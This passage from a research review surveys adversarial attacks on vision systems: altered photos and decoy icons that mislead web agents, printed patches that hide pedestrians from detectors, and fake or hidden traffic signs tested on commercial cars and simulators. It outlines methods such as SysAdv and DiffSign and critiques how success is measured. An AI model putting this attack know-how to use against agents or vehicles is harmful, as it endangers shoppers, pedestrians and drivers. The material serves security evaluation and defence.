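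The 22% overstates what a single altered page would achieve, because it includes every case where any of up to 15 attempts succeeded. After the first round of three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had missed in only 7% to 8% of cases. Yang and colleagues also scored single clicks on static screenshots, so an agent that would have noticed its mistake on the next page still counted as fooled. Their attacker can also paste icons anywhere on the screen, which a seller with one product photo cannot do.

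Comparing chosen icons with random ones helps separate deception from distraction. On UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the researchers continued each trial after the first miss and recorded where the later clicks landed. With random icons, the model continued to miss the correct button in 58% of attempts but clicked on an added icon in fewer than 1%. With chosen icons, it missed equally often but clicked on a decoy in 23%. Counting only misses would not have distinguished the two kinds of icon, and measuring only disruption in VisInject would have a similar limitation.

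### Products in use

A commercial agent combines a closed model with other software, and the attacker can inspect neither. None of the experiments on closed models in this section tested such a product on a whole task with a perturbed photo on the page. The picture tests ended when the model described the image, and the icon tests ended after a single click. None of these papers documents anyone using a pixel perturbation against a deployed agent outside research. Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration on Perplexity's Comet browser involved a real product, but it used faint written instructions instead of a pixel perturbation.

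A shortage of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because victims might not notice the attack. A shopper who receives the wrong carpet will probably blame the agent's judgement. The product photo looks normal and contains no text for an investigator to find later. To identify the cause, someone would have to keep the exact image and run the agent again with a clean copy.

Attackers may also have little reason to alter images yet. Liu and Lao argue that anyone who wants reliable results would find written instructions or ordinary deception easier than their attack. But Yang, Jin and colleagues point out that safety training and filters increasingly catch malicious instructions. As they catch more, altered photos without words become more attractive, particularly to a seller who only needs a carpet to look like a slightly better match.

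## Printed patches tested through a camera

A patch that works on digital photos may fail on paper, so researchers print it and film it. The standard experiment has five steps.

1. Run a detector on a set of photos of people. Its boxes serve as the reference, so nobody has to label the photos by hand.
2. Paste the patch at a fixed spot in every box, with random changes in size, angle and brightness, and adjust its pixels until the detector loses the people.
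3. Print the result on paper, card or cloth.
4. Film someone wearing or holding the print, ideally alongside a second recording with a blank sheet.
5. Run the detector on the frames and count how often it misses the person.

These tests run the detector alone, usually on saved frames. If it misses the person, that shows the patch's effect can survive printing and filming, but not that a car would fail to brake or a burglar alarm would stay silent, because both also depend on software that the tests leave out.

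Later work followed the example of Thys and colleagues, who in 2019 made a 40 cm printed sheet to hide people from surveillance cameras. They counted the people a detector missed in digital images but gave no such count for the filmed sheet, reporting only that it seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position.

### A pedestrian filmed from a slow car

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, attached an A4 print of their patch to the chest of a pedestrian, who stood still facing an approaching car. The car started 20 metres away and drove at about 7 km/h while an iPhone inside it recorded 30 frames per second. With a blank sheet, the detector found the pedestrian reliably, with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed the pedestrian in 69 consecutive frames (2.3 seconds), over roughly the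 last 4 metres. In the same setting, three older patches, including the one from 2019, caused runs of only 5 to 12 missed frames, or at most 0.4 seconds.

The 2.3 seconds depend heavily on the car's speed. At 7 km/h, a car covers about 4.5 metres in that time. At 30 km/h, it would cover the same distance in about half a second, and the run would shrink to about 16 frames even if the patch worked just as well.

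Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they consider a miss farther away unlikely to cause much danger. That is reasonable for a car at jogging pace, but Zhao, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, so it would have to start braking long before it reached the range where this patch worked best. A sheet also covers only about one twenty-fifth as many pixels at 20 metres as at 4 metres, so the attack is hardest at the distances where a miss is dangerous.

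The comparison uses one duration per patch. Cao and colleagues used the same car, phone, pedestrian and road for all recordings, but acknowledge they could not fully control the light, background or exact positions. The gap between 69 frames and 12 is large, but without repeated drives we can't tell how much either number would vary.

### Tests at arm's length

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles, for a total of 180. Volunteers wore a 24 cm square print and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the wearer faced the camera, and somewhat less well from the sides.

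The patch was less effective at half a metre, even though the print looks largest to the camera there. This may be because a person that close no longer fits in the frame, while the photos used to compute such patches mostly show whole bodies.

Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but most security cameras are much farther from the people they film. A patch would have to be 96 cm wide to look as large at 6 metres as this print does at 1.5. The number of trials is also small. If a patch succeeds in 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to above 90%, so small differences between angles could be due to chance.

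*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, a patch designed for driving scenes. They computed it on two detectors at once, adjusting each detector's weight as they optimised the patch so that it would not suit only one of them. Their numbers come from patches pasted digitally onto everyday photos. On one of the two photo collections, the average mAP across three detectors was 28.3% with AdvAD, 32.1% with the 2019 patch, 50.5% with a plain white square and 56.3% with random noise. The pattern therefore matters a good deal, but AdvAD is only slightly stronger than the 2019 patch.

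Zhu and colleagues provide less evidence for the physical part of their work. They printed patched pictures and photographed them, then put printed patches on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They also placed patches on trucks in a driving simulator. They report high success rates in the physical tests but give only example pictures, with no count of successes and failures. The pictures are evidence that the patch can work on a real vehicle, but they don't show how often it fails.

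In all three of these papers, the researchers tested their own patch and found it stronger overall than its rivals. But their scores for the same rival can differ widely. In digital tests on YOLOv2, with the detector's mAP without a patch set to 100%, Cao and colleagues found that the 2019 patch reduced it to 76%, while Yan and colleagues found that it fell to 6%. Much of the difference probably comes from the photos. Cao and colleagues averaged over eight collections, mostly high-resolution street scenes with small pedestrians, while Yan and colleagues used the collection on which the patch was developed, which shows larger pedestrians.

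### Distance, angle and light

Two studies tested patches based on other groups' methods, so the researchers had one less reason to choose conditions that favoured the patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) mainly compared defences, but they also recorded how printed patches performed against undefended detectors. They photographed 30 kinds of patch with one iPhone at several distances and angles and under five levels of light, producing 540 frames.

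The detector's AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. (The paper lists test distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, so the 60% probably belongs to the 3-metre frames.) The attacks also weakened as the light got brighter. Even with defences running, AP was lowest when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

If the researchers divided the 540 frames evenly, each kind of patch got 18. Five levels of light and three distances make 15 combinations even at one angle, so the test can show general trends but provides little evidence about any single patch.

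An older test on clothing found a steeper decline with distance. In *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023), people wore T-shirts with a 30 cm print, and the best patch hid them from YOLOv2 in 53% of images at 2 to 4 metres. It did worse at 5 to 7 metres and had no effect at 8 to 10, where the print was small and blurred. At 2 metres, it succeeded in 70% of images when the wearer faced the camera. The rate fell as the wearer turned sideways, then rose to a lower peak when the print on their back came into view.

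The choice of detector mattered about as much as the distance. On a separate set of 160 close-range images, the same patch succeeded 57% and 34% of the time against the two detectors Tan and colleagues had used to compute it, and 31%, 21% and 16% of the time against three others. The images came from four sets of videos. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 160 images contain much less information than 160 separate encounters would.

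Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, changed one condition at a time to see which changes stop a patch from working. Their fixed indoor scene contained a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a spoon, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They tested two patches, one that could go anywhere in the scene and one that had to overlap the object it was meant to hide. They then repeated each change digitally to see whether a simulation would have predicted the result.

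Changes of size and angle mostly affected printed patches the same way as digital ones. Larger patches worked better both digitally and in print, though the digital ones were stronger throughout. The patch that could be placed anywhere still worked when tilted or turned by up to about 40 degrees, but it failed when rotated by more than 20 degrees, like a crooked picture on a wall. It also had no effect on objects more than about 400 pixels away. The overlapping patch cut the detector's confidence in the pictured person from 0.70 to 0.19 when it faced the camera. When the patch was tilted or turned by 60 degrees, the confidence recovered to between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on the direction.

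Light was much harder to simulate. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure time and made the room brighter. Once the image was overexposed, the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. Pixel values stop at 255, so if brighter light doubles two neighbouring values of 150 and 220, both end up at 255 and the contrast disappears. Dimming the room had little effect on the printed patch. The digital patch worked equally well at every brightness.

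Clipping might explain why brighter light weakened the patches in the 540-frame test, but a phone normally adjusts its exposure, which prevents most clipping. Brighter light may also make a person easier to detect.

Coloured light produced the largest gap between print and simulation. Under one setting of a coloured lamp, the detector had a mAP of 0.40 with the printed patch in the scene. When the researchers simulated the lamp by recolouring a normal photo of the scene, the mAP was 0.14, about 64% lower, so the simulation made the patch look far more effective than it was. Under blue to purple light, the printed patch failed altogether. A likely reason is that inks reflect some colours of light more than others. Red ink reflects little blue light, for example, so a blue lamp darkens some parts of the pattern much more than others.

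Schack and colleagues found the closest digital match with a small neural network developed using only 28 images, so part of the gap may reflect a poor match. They also used one scene, ordinary paper and no movement. But they repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second camera, which few studies of printed patches do.

### The same patches from different positions

The same printed patches can have very different success rates depending on the camera's distance and angle. Yuan and Zhang measured this in the physical part of AdvScene. They stuck printed patches on seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from many positions, averaging about 305 images per object. The target was an image classifier, so the rates don't carry over directly to detectors, but distance and angle change how a flat print appears in the image in the same way for both.

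| Distance | Camera within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no images |

The average over all the images was 45.3%, but it depends on the mix of positions. If 80 of 100 images were taken close and head-on and the other 20 head-on from beyond 3 metres, these rates would give an average of 55%. With the same patches and the proportions reversed, the average would be 32%.

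The 66.9% is an exception, since slanted views usually weaken a patch. Some patches were probably stronger than others, so the result might reflect which objects happened to appear in that group's images.

Averages can also hide errors in a simulation. Yuan and Zhang's 3D reconstructions predicted an overall success rate of 46.0%, close to the measured 45.3%, a match they report as 99.3% consistency. Beyond 3 metres, however, the reconstructions predicted 42% and 35%, while the camera tests measured 25% and 20%. Underestimates at short range partly offset these errors in the overall rate. Yuan and Zhang therefore relied on the reconstructions mainly for near and medium distances.

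They then tested the method on two detectors, with patches on objects in 59 reconstructed scenes and on traffic signs in 28 scenes from the driving company Waymo's footage. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene, far more than anyone could practically photograph. In the driving scenes, a patch's effect usually faded faster as the view changed, and how fast it faded depended on the direction of the change. A car passes a roadside sign on only one side, so moving the camera one way makes the sign look more slanted and moving it the other way makes it look less so. The two detectors also failed in different views of the same patch. The tests didn't involve printing or filming patches, so they provide evidence about viewing geometry but not about the effects of ink, glare or motion blur.

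### One recording, several success rates

The studies also define success differently. Some count the frames in which the detector misses the person, some report the longest run of such frames, and others report the fall in AP. Even "misses" has more than one meaning. A box usually counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detector that draws a small box around a pedestrian's head has found the person in a practical sense, but under this rule the result is a miss.

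Suppose a camera films 60 frames, or two seconds, of a pedestrian wearing a patch. In 24 frames the detector draws a good box, in 12 it draws only a small box around the head, and in 24 it draws nothing. The longest run with no box is 9 frames. When the pedestrian wears a blank sheet instead, the detector draws a good box in 54 frames and nothing in 6.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
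| Frames without a correct box | (12 + 24) / 60 | 60% |
| Frames without any box on the person | 24 / 60 | 40% |
| The same, minus the blank-sheet rate | 40% − 10% | 30 points |
| Fall in AP | from 90% to between 27% and 40% | 50 to 63 points |
| Longest run without any box | 9 frames | 0.3 seconds |

AP ranges from about 27% to 40%, depending on the detector's confidence in each box. It is 40% if the detector is more confident in its good boxes than in the head boxes. If the reverse is true, AP falls to about 27% under the usual calculation, although the pedestrian is no better hidden. If all 24 frames without a box were consecutive, none of the percentages would change, but the longest run without a box would be 0.8 seconds.

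Cao and colleagues criticise AP and the usual ASR for counting such partial boxes as successful attacks, since a car would probably still slow down for a pedestrian whose upper body it has detected. They propose a stricter rule that counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them. In a digital test on pedestrian photos, one of their patches had an average ASR across seven detectors of 61% by the usual rule but 28% by theirs.

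Their measure is also more lenient because it counts an image as a success if even one person in it is completely hidden. If a patch hides one of three people, a per-person measure gives 33% and theirs gives 100%. On crowded street scenes, it was sometimes higher than the usual ASR. Patches of random noise scored between 16% and 23% on this measure, depending on the detector, so part of any score comes from covering people up. For detectors, Yuan and Zhang subtract the failures that occur in the same views without a patch. This removes misses caused by a difficult view, but not those caused by covering part of the object.

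The most useful measure depends on what the detector controls. An alarm triggered by a single detection would go off during the two-second recording whether the researchers reported 60% or 30%, but an alarm that waits for a full second of unbroken detections might not. For a car, the length of the gap matters more than the share of missed frames, because the tracker can bridge a short gap. The 2.3-second gap that Cao and colleagues recorded might be too long to bridge, but the detector had already found the pedestrian at least some of the time from farther away, and it was not connected to the car's brakes.

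## Tests on commercial cars and complete driving systems

A carmaker's software might react to a patch differently from the stand-alone detectors that Cao and colleagues tested, and carmakers rarely disclose how their software works. Researchers therefore either drive a commercial car past an altered object or connect a detector to the rest of a driving system in a simulator. Most use traffic signs. Many cars show the signs they recognise on the dashboard, so a passenger can record the result without access to the software.

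### One car in 2019

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of this kind by Harman, a car electronics supplier, which aimed to make a car misread speed limits. The researchers could not print hundreds of full-size signs to see which ones worked, so they first reduced the number of candidates.

1. They computed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on their own classifier, using only shades of grey so that the changes could pass for wear.
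2. They showed each sign on a television, photographed it from various distances and angles, and ran a different classifier on the photos.
3. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly. The team chose by hand which of these to print.

They then drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled it, and did so on almost every lap. Some made the car report the wrong speed limit. Others unexpectedly froze its sign recognition for about a minute, which the researchers also counted as a success.

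The 40% success rate applies only to the best signs in the batch. Even if the team had printed all 100 and 40 had worked, that would be under 3% of the original 1,500, although some of the discarded signs might also have worked. The low rate would matter little to an attacker, who needs only one good sign and can test candidates cheaply on a television. The larger uncertainty is whether other cars would have made the same mistakes.

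### Four cars on a rooftop

For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but they agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested.

The team tested three published hiding attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, and by Jia and colleagues (2022). Jia and colleagues had reported success on an unnamed commercial car. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three attacks. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better in the original test conditions. The team computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, for stop signs and for 25 mph speed limit signs.

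The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Car | Attacks that hid a stop sign | Attacks that hid a speed limit sign | Remembers signs |
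|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Function not available | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Function not available | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Function not available | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. Both successful attacks were on C2, and each hid the stop sign in all three runs. The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work on these cars. One of the two successful attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues, had the lowest transfer rate in its original paper, 18.9%. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest, 89.8%, and failed on every car.

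With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing every run. The low speed probably also helped the cars, because it gave them many more frames of each sign than they would get in traffic. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

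### Spatial memorisation

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% comes from what the researchers counted. The original papers counted frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the car tests counted whole drives. The difference matters mainly because what most of these cars displayed didn't depend only on what the camera detected at that instant.

Wang, Xie and colleagues parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds, and removed the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present in every trial, and C1 never did. An ordinary tracker drops a missing object within about three seconds, but C2, C3 and C4 store a sign's type and position until they have passed it, however long that takes. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

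This makes it much harder to hide a sign and much easier to make a car detect one that isn't there. Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and assume for simplicity that the chances are independent. A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance has to succeed at all 20, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each chance has to succeed just once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

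In practice, results in successive frames are not independent. A sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a pattern that hides it in one will probably hide it in the next. Hiding attacks should therefore succeed more than 12% of the time in this example, and appearing attacks less than 88%. The rooftop results fit this, because every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three.

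These results fit less well with the idea that memory protected the cars. C1 has no such memory, yet it resisted all six attacks, while the car that failed had one. With only four cars, differences between their detectors could easily outweigh the effect of memory. The researchers call memory only one potential major factor.

### New scores for old attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures that other researchers can calculate without a car. They divide the approach to the sign into n equal stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. Then

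SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

with k = d / (n · v · t). SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Here d is the distance from which the detector normally finds the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. The exponent k is the number of chances to memorise it in each stretch.

If hiding and appearing attacks have the same frame-by-frame success rates, SysAA is always at least as high as SysHA. For example, with five chances and a 50% success rate at each, SysHA is 3% for the hiding attack and SysAA is 97% for the appearing attack, while the usual average would be 50% for both.

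The scores depend heavily on t. For example, suppose a hiding attack succeeds in 90% of frames over the last 30 metres, with the car travelling at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise the sign, it has about two chances to detect it and the attack scores 79%. If it needs only a twentieth of a second, it has about 45 chances and the score falls below 1%. The parking test showed only that one second is enough. The researchers therefore averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds, so their revised rates combine very different scores.

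They applied SysHA to printed stop signs that they filmed outdoors:

| Hiding attack | Known model: average over frames | Known model: SysHA | Other models: average over frames | Other models: SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues had also published an appearing attack. Their hiding attack was about three times as successful as their appearing attack on the known model by the frame average, but the appearing attack did better by the new measures, with 87.6% against 45.1% on the known model and 64.2% against 12.4% on others. Their nested print, which combines a long-range and a short-range pattern, also lost most of its advantage under the new measures. Nesting raised an appearing attack's frame average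 from below 70% to above 80%, but its SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, because the plain version nearly always succeeded at least once.

SysHA can understate the danger of an attack. It counts an attack as failed if the system detects the sign at 7 metres, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so a warning at 7 metres is of little use to the driver. The attack by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues hid the sign in at least 99% of frames beyond 15 metres and failed mostly at close range. Applying the SysHA formula only to distances beyond 15 metres would raise the attack's score from 45% to more than 90%.

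### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An earlier study from the same research group also focused on braking distance. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each detector found them. They then used a driving simulator that randomly deleted detections to match the measured detection rate at each distance. A tracker, a planner and a speed controller processed the remaining detections. The simulation ran in a closed loop, so the car's braking changed its distance from the sign and therefore the next detection rate.

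One simulation study tested five combinations of published stop-sign attacks and detectors at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs each. Four of the attacks made the detector miss the sign in 41% to 71% of cases, averaged over all distances, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign.

The 71% average for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2 is misleading because it includes distances beyond 20 metres, where the attack scored 100% even though the detector never found the clean sign either. Over the shorter distances, the attack's average was about 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

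The other attacks also failed near the point where the car had to start braking, which at 30 mph was about 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues in 90.4% of frames, too often for the tracker to drop it.

In the 2024 study, the same attack method hid the sign from the same type of detector in 99.2% of frames at that distance. The 2023 study used sign images supplied by the original authors, while the 2024 study used a rebuilt version. The exact detectors may also have differed, so neither figure should count as the attack's true strength.

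Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the attacker computes the pattern. Their method, SysAdv, has two parts.

- **Realistic sizes.** Earlier attackers trained their patterns on small and large signs equally often. A sign that is 30 pixels wide at 40 metres is 60 pixels wide at 20 metres. At a steady speed the car takes as long to cover those 20 metres as the remaining 20, over which the sign grows far larger. Most frames therefore show a small sign, and SysAdv weights each size s by 1/s².
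- **Distances that matter.** SysAdv trains the pattern only for distances between the point where the detector first finds a clean sign and the point where the car can no longer stop in time. The pattern doesn't have to work any closer than that.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs through the stop sign, original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
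| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Realistic sizes alone raised it to 20%, and the restricted range alone raised it to 28%. The 10% result also required an extra smoothness term in the loss. The table includes only combinations of attack and speed in which the simulated car always stopped for the clean sign, so it leaves out three.

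The finding of zero violations for the original attacks holds only for stop signs and the simulator's default settings. With other tracking and braking settings at 35 mph, the original attack by Jia and colleagues caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all of them when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² rather than 6 m/s². By the usual formula, stopping from 35 mph takes about 36 metres at the gentler rate and about 20 at the harder one. The detector could barely detect the altered sign beyond 30 metres but detected it easily at 20, so a car that braked hard could still stop in time.

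Attacks on pedestrian detection succeeded more often than attacks on stop sign detection. An older adversarial T-shirt pattern, designed without any model of the car, led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and the SysAdv version in about 82%. The researchers added the patterns to real footage digitally. They report no collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary shirts, so some of these collisions might have happened without the patterns.

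The simulator may also have understated the danger because it deleted each detection independently, as in the 20-moment calculation, while real misses tend to come in clusters. If a detector misses 60% of frames at random, a given run of six frames has about a 5% chance of containing no detection. Clustering makes it more likely that a gap is too long for the tracker to bridge. However, SysAdv requires full access to the detector, and the researchers did not try it on a real car.

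### A false sign on two production cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on production cars. They used a text-to-image model to produce posters that resemble logos or street art. One loss term made the picture more likely to be detected as a traffic sign, and another removed features that people would recognise, such as the word "STOP". Of 121 people surveyed, 21% thought the picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a clean sign. Only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so many people would probably find it odd.

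The researchers drove two cars from leading brands past 60 cm posters, ten times for each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. A passenger watched the displays. In 97% of runs, the displays showed a nonexistent 5 km/h speed limit or children's crossing.

This is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks on the rooftop, as one would expect if a single false detection is enough. But memory may not be the main reason, because DiffSign was already effective without it. In outdoor tests, it fooled a research detector in 83.3% of frames, averaged over both kinds of sign. The cars and attacks also differed.

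The 97% refers to what the car displayed, and the researchers did not measure whether it braked. They tested braking only in simulation, with a false stop sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three older versions of the attack, because it recognised the older patterns only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

### Small robots with real wheels

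Researchers can take more risks with toy-sized vehicles. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two research robots that follow a track by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. They reported measurements from one of the robots, with ten runs per attack. Each run included five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

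The pixel attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the robot's software and could alter each frame before the neural network received it. PGD shifted the steering by 0.42 on average, in the robot's own units. It also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, because the robot's computer had to calculate the attack while driving. The slowdown alone probably explains little of the steering shift, because when the researchers only dropped frames, the frame rate fell by 74.8% but the steering changed by less than 0.1.

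This is still weak evidence about adversarial images on roads. Each attack could change a pixel's value by up to about 57 on a 0–255 scale, and it started from random noise of up to that size. The ten optimisation steps that followed could together change a pixel by only a tenth as much, so most of the alteration was noise. The only physical attack projected false lane lines onto the floor, which shifted the steering by 0.27. A person would also see those lines, so the robot was following a fake marking rather than misreading an image.

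### Whether the rest of the car protects it

Some researchers conclude from such results that the design of a complete driving system weakens these attacks. Memory and tracking fill gaps in detection, late braking gives the detector more chances, and other sensors or the driver may correct an error. Similarly, an agent's software often fails to carry out what an altered picture made the model write. Others reply that the published attacks failed because nobody had designed them for the whole system. Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen co-wrote the papers on the rooftop tests, SysAdv and DiffSign, which together supply evidence for both views.

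How much an additional safety feature helps depends on where it gets its information. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied OpenPilot, software that drivers can add to more than 300 car models. They simulated the effect of a patch on the back of the car ahead by changing OpenPilot's estimate of the distance to that car. The emergency brake in their study calculates the time to collision by dividing the gap by the closing speed.

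If a car at 50 mph is 20 metres behind one at 30 mph, they will collide in about 2.2 seconds, and the car brakes fully under the simulation's rules. If a patch makes the gap look like 60 metres, the calculated time is 6.7 seconds and the car does not brake automatically. An emergency brake with its own radar would still react correctly, but one that relies on the same camera would also fail. Chen and colleagues note that both designs exist, and that some cars switch emergency braking off while the assistance system is on.

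Drivers can help prevent accidents if they react quickly. The simulated drivers took 2.5 seconds to react by default, during which a car at 50 mph travels 56 metres. Attacks that steered the car sideways were the hardest to counter, although very alert drivers prevented noticeably more of those accidents.

Some newer driving systems may have fewer of these protective layers. An end-to-end planner turns camera images directly into a path, without a separate detector and tracker. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on such planners using recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The patches did not make the planners leave the road or drive the wrong way. No car carried out the plans, so the tests don't show whether they would have caused crashes.

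The evidence for protection is strongest for hiding attacks on signs, because real cars resisted most of the published methods. Attacks designed to overcome that protection have succeeded only in simulation, and only when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Evidence from real cars suggests that appearing attacks do work, at least in changing what the dashboard displays. None of the vehicle tests described here used a robotaxi.

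### Incidents outside research

None of these studies describes a crash or traffic violation on a public road caused by an adversarial sign or patch. Three related news reports from 2026 do not establish a malicious attack on a vehicle either. One, Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), describes a car that Flock's licence plate cameras could not recognise as a car. The cameras failed in use, but they do not control a vehicle. Another, University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), warns, based on research rather than an incident, that black and white stripes could make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

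The third report, Antipov's (2026) *Красные огни мигали, знак «Стоп» был поднят*, describes a US check of 2,895 Waymo robotaxis after one drove on despite a raised stop sign and flashing red lights. He attributes the check to a failed fix in the driving software. As with a web agent's wrong purchase, people could plausibly mistake a real attack for an ordinary fault like this, and the attacker may have removed the sticker before anyone looks for it.

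## Whether one perturbation can mislead both an agent and a detector

Similar optimisation methods produce the carpet seller's photo and the pedestrian's printed sheet, so a single image might be able to do both jobs. Whether it can depends on what "the same perturbation" means. The phrase can refer to three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- The same pixels fool both systems. To show this, researchers have to compute one image and run it, unchanged, through an agent and a separately trained detector. They also need a control, such as random noise of the same strength, because almost any damage to a picture lowers accuracy a little.
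- The same method produces an attack on each system. Here researchers can compute a new image for each target, and they only have to show that each image works on its own target.
- Both systems share an underlying weakness. Two successful attacks don't prove this, because the systems might fail for unrelated reasons. Researchers would have to find a common cause, change it, and check that both systems become easier or harder to fool.

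There is good evidence for the claim about methods and some evidence for a shared weakness. None of the studies below was designed to test the same pixels on a web agent and a separate detector.

### One image, four tasks, one model

A unified VLM does several jobs with one set of parameters. The user's instruction decides whether it describes a photo or lists the objects in it with boxes. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a benchmark to test whether one altered photo could fool such a model on four tasks at once. It contains 3,000 everyday photos. In each, the attacker wants the model to take one object for another, such as a cat for a dog, and the four tasks have different criteria for success:

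1. Captioning: the description mentions a dog and no cat.
2. Object detection: the model reports a dog where the cat is.
3. Region recognition: the model receives a box around the cat and labels it a dog.
4. Localisation: the model has to find a dog and draws a box around the cat.

Studies from 2023 and 2024 tried the same images on several tasks but reported a separate success rate for each. If an attack changes the captions of 60 out of 100 photos and the detections of 60, both may have changed on the same 60 photos or on as few as 20. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reused images that disrupt photo-text matching on captioning and on visual grounding (finding the part of a photo that fits a phrase).

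CRAFT, an attack by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, changes features that all four tasks use. It finds the squares of the image encoder's grid that cover the cat, then adjusts the pixels so that those squares' features move towards the embedding of the word "dog" and away from the embeddings of "cat" and other objects. When the researchers used features from the whole photo instead, the share of photos that fooled all four tasks fell from 47.1% to 15.0%.

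In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test an attack called CoEvoAttack. It keeps several candidate perturbations, combines and randomly varies the best ones, and changes only the pixels in a box around the object. Their main tests used a perturbation budget of 32/255, twice that of the 2025 study.

The table shows attack success rates on the unified model Florence-2. The first four rows are attacks from the 2025 study, each targeting only one task.

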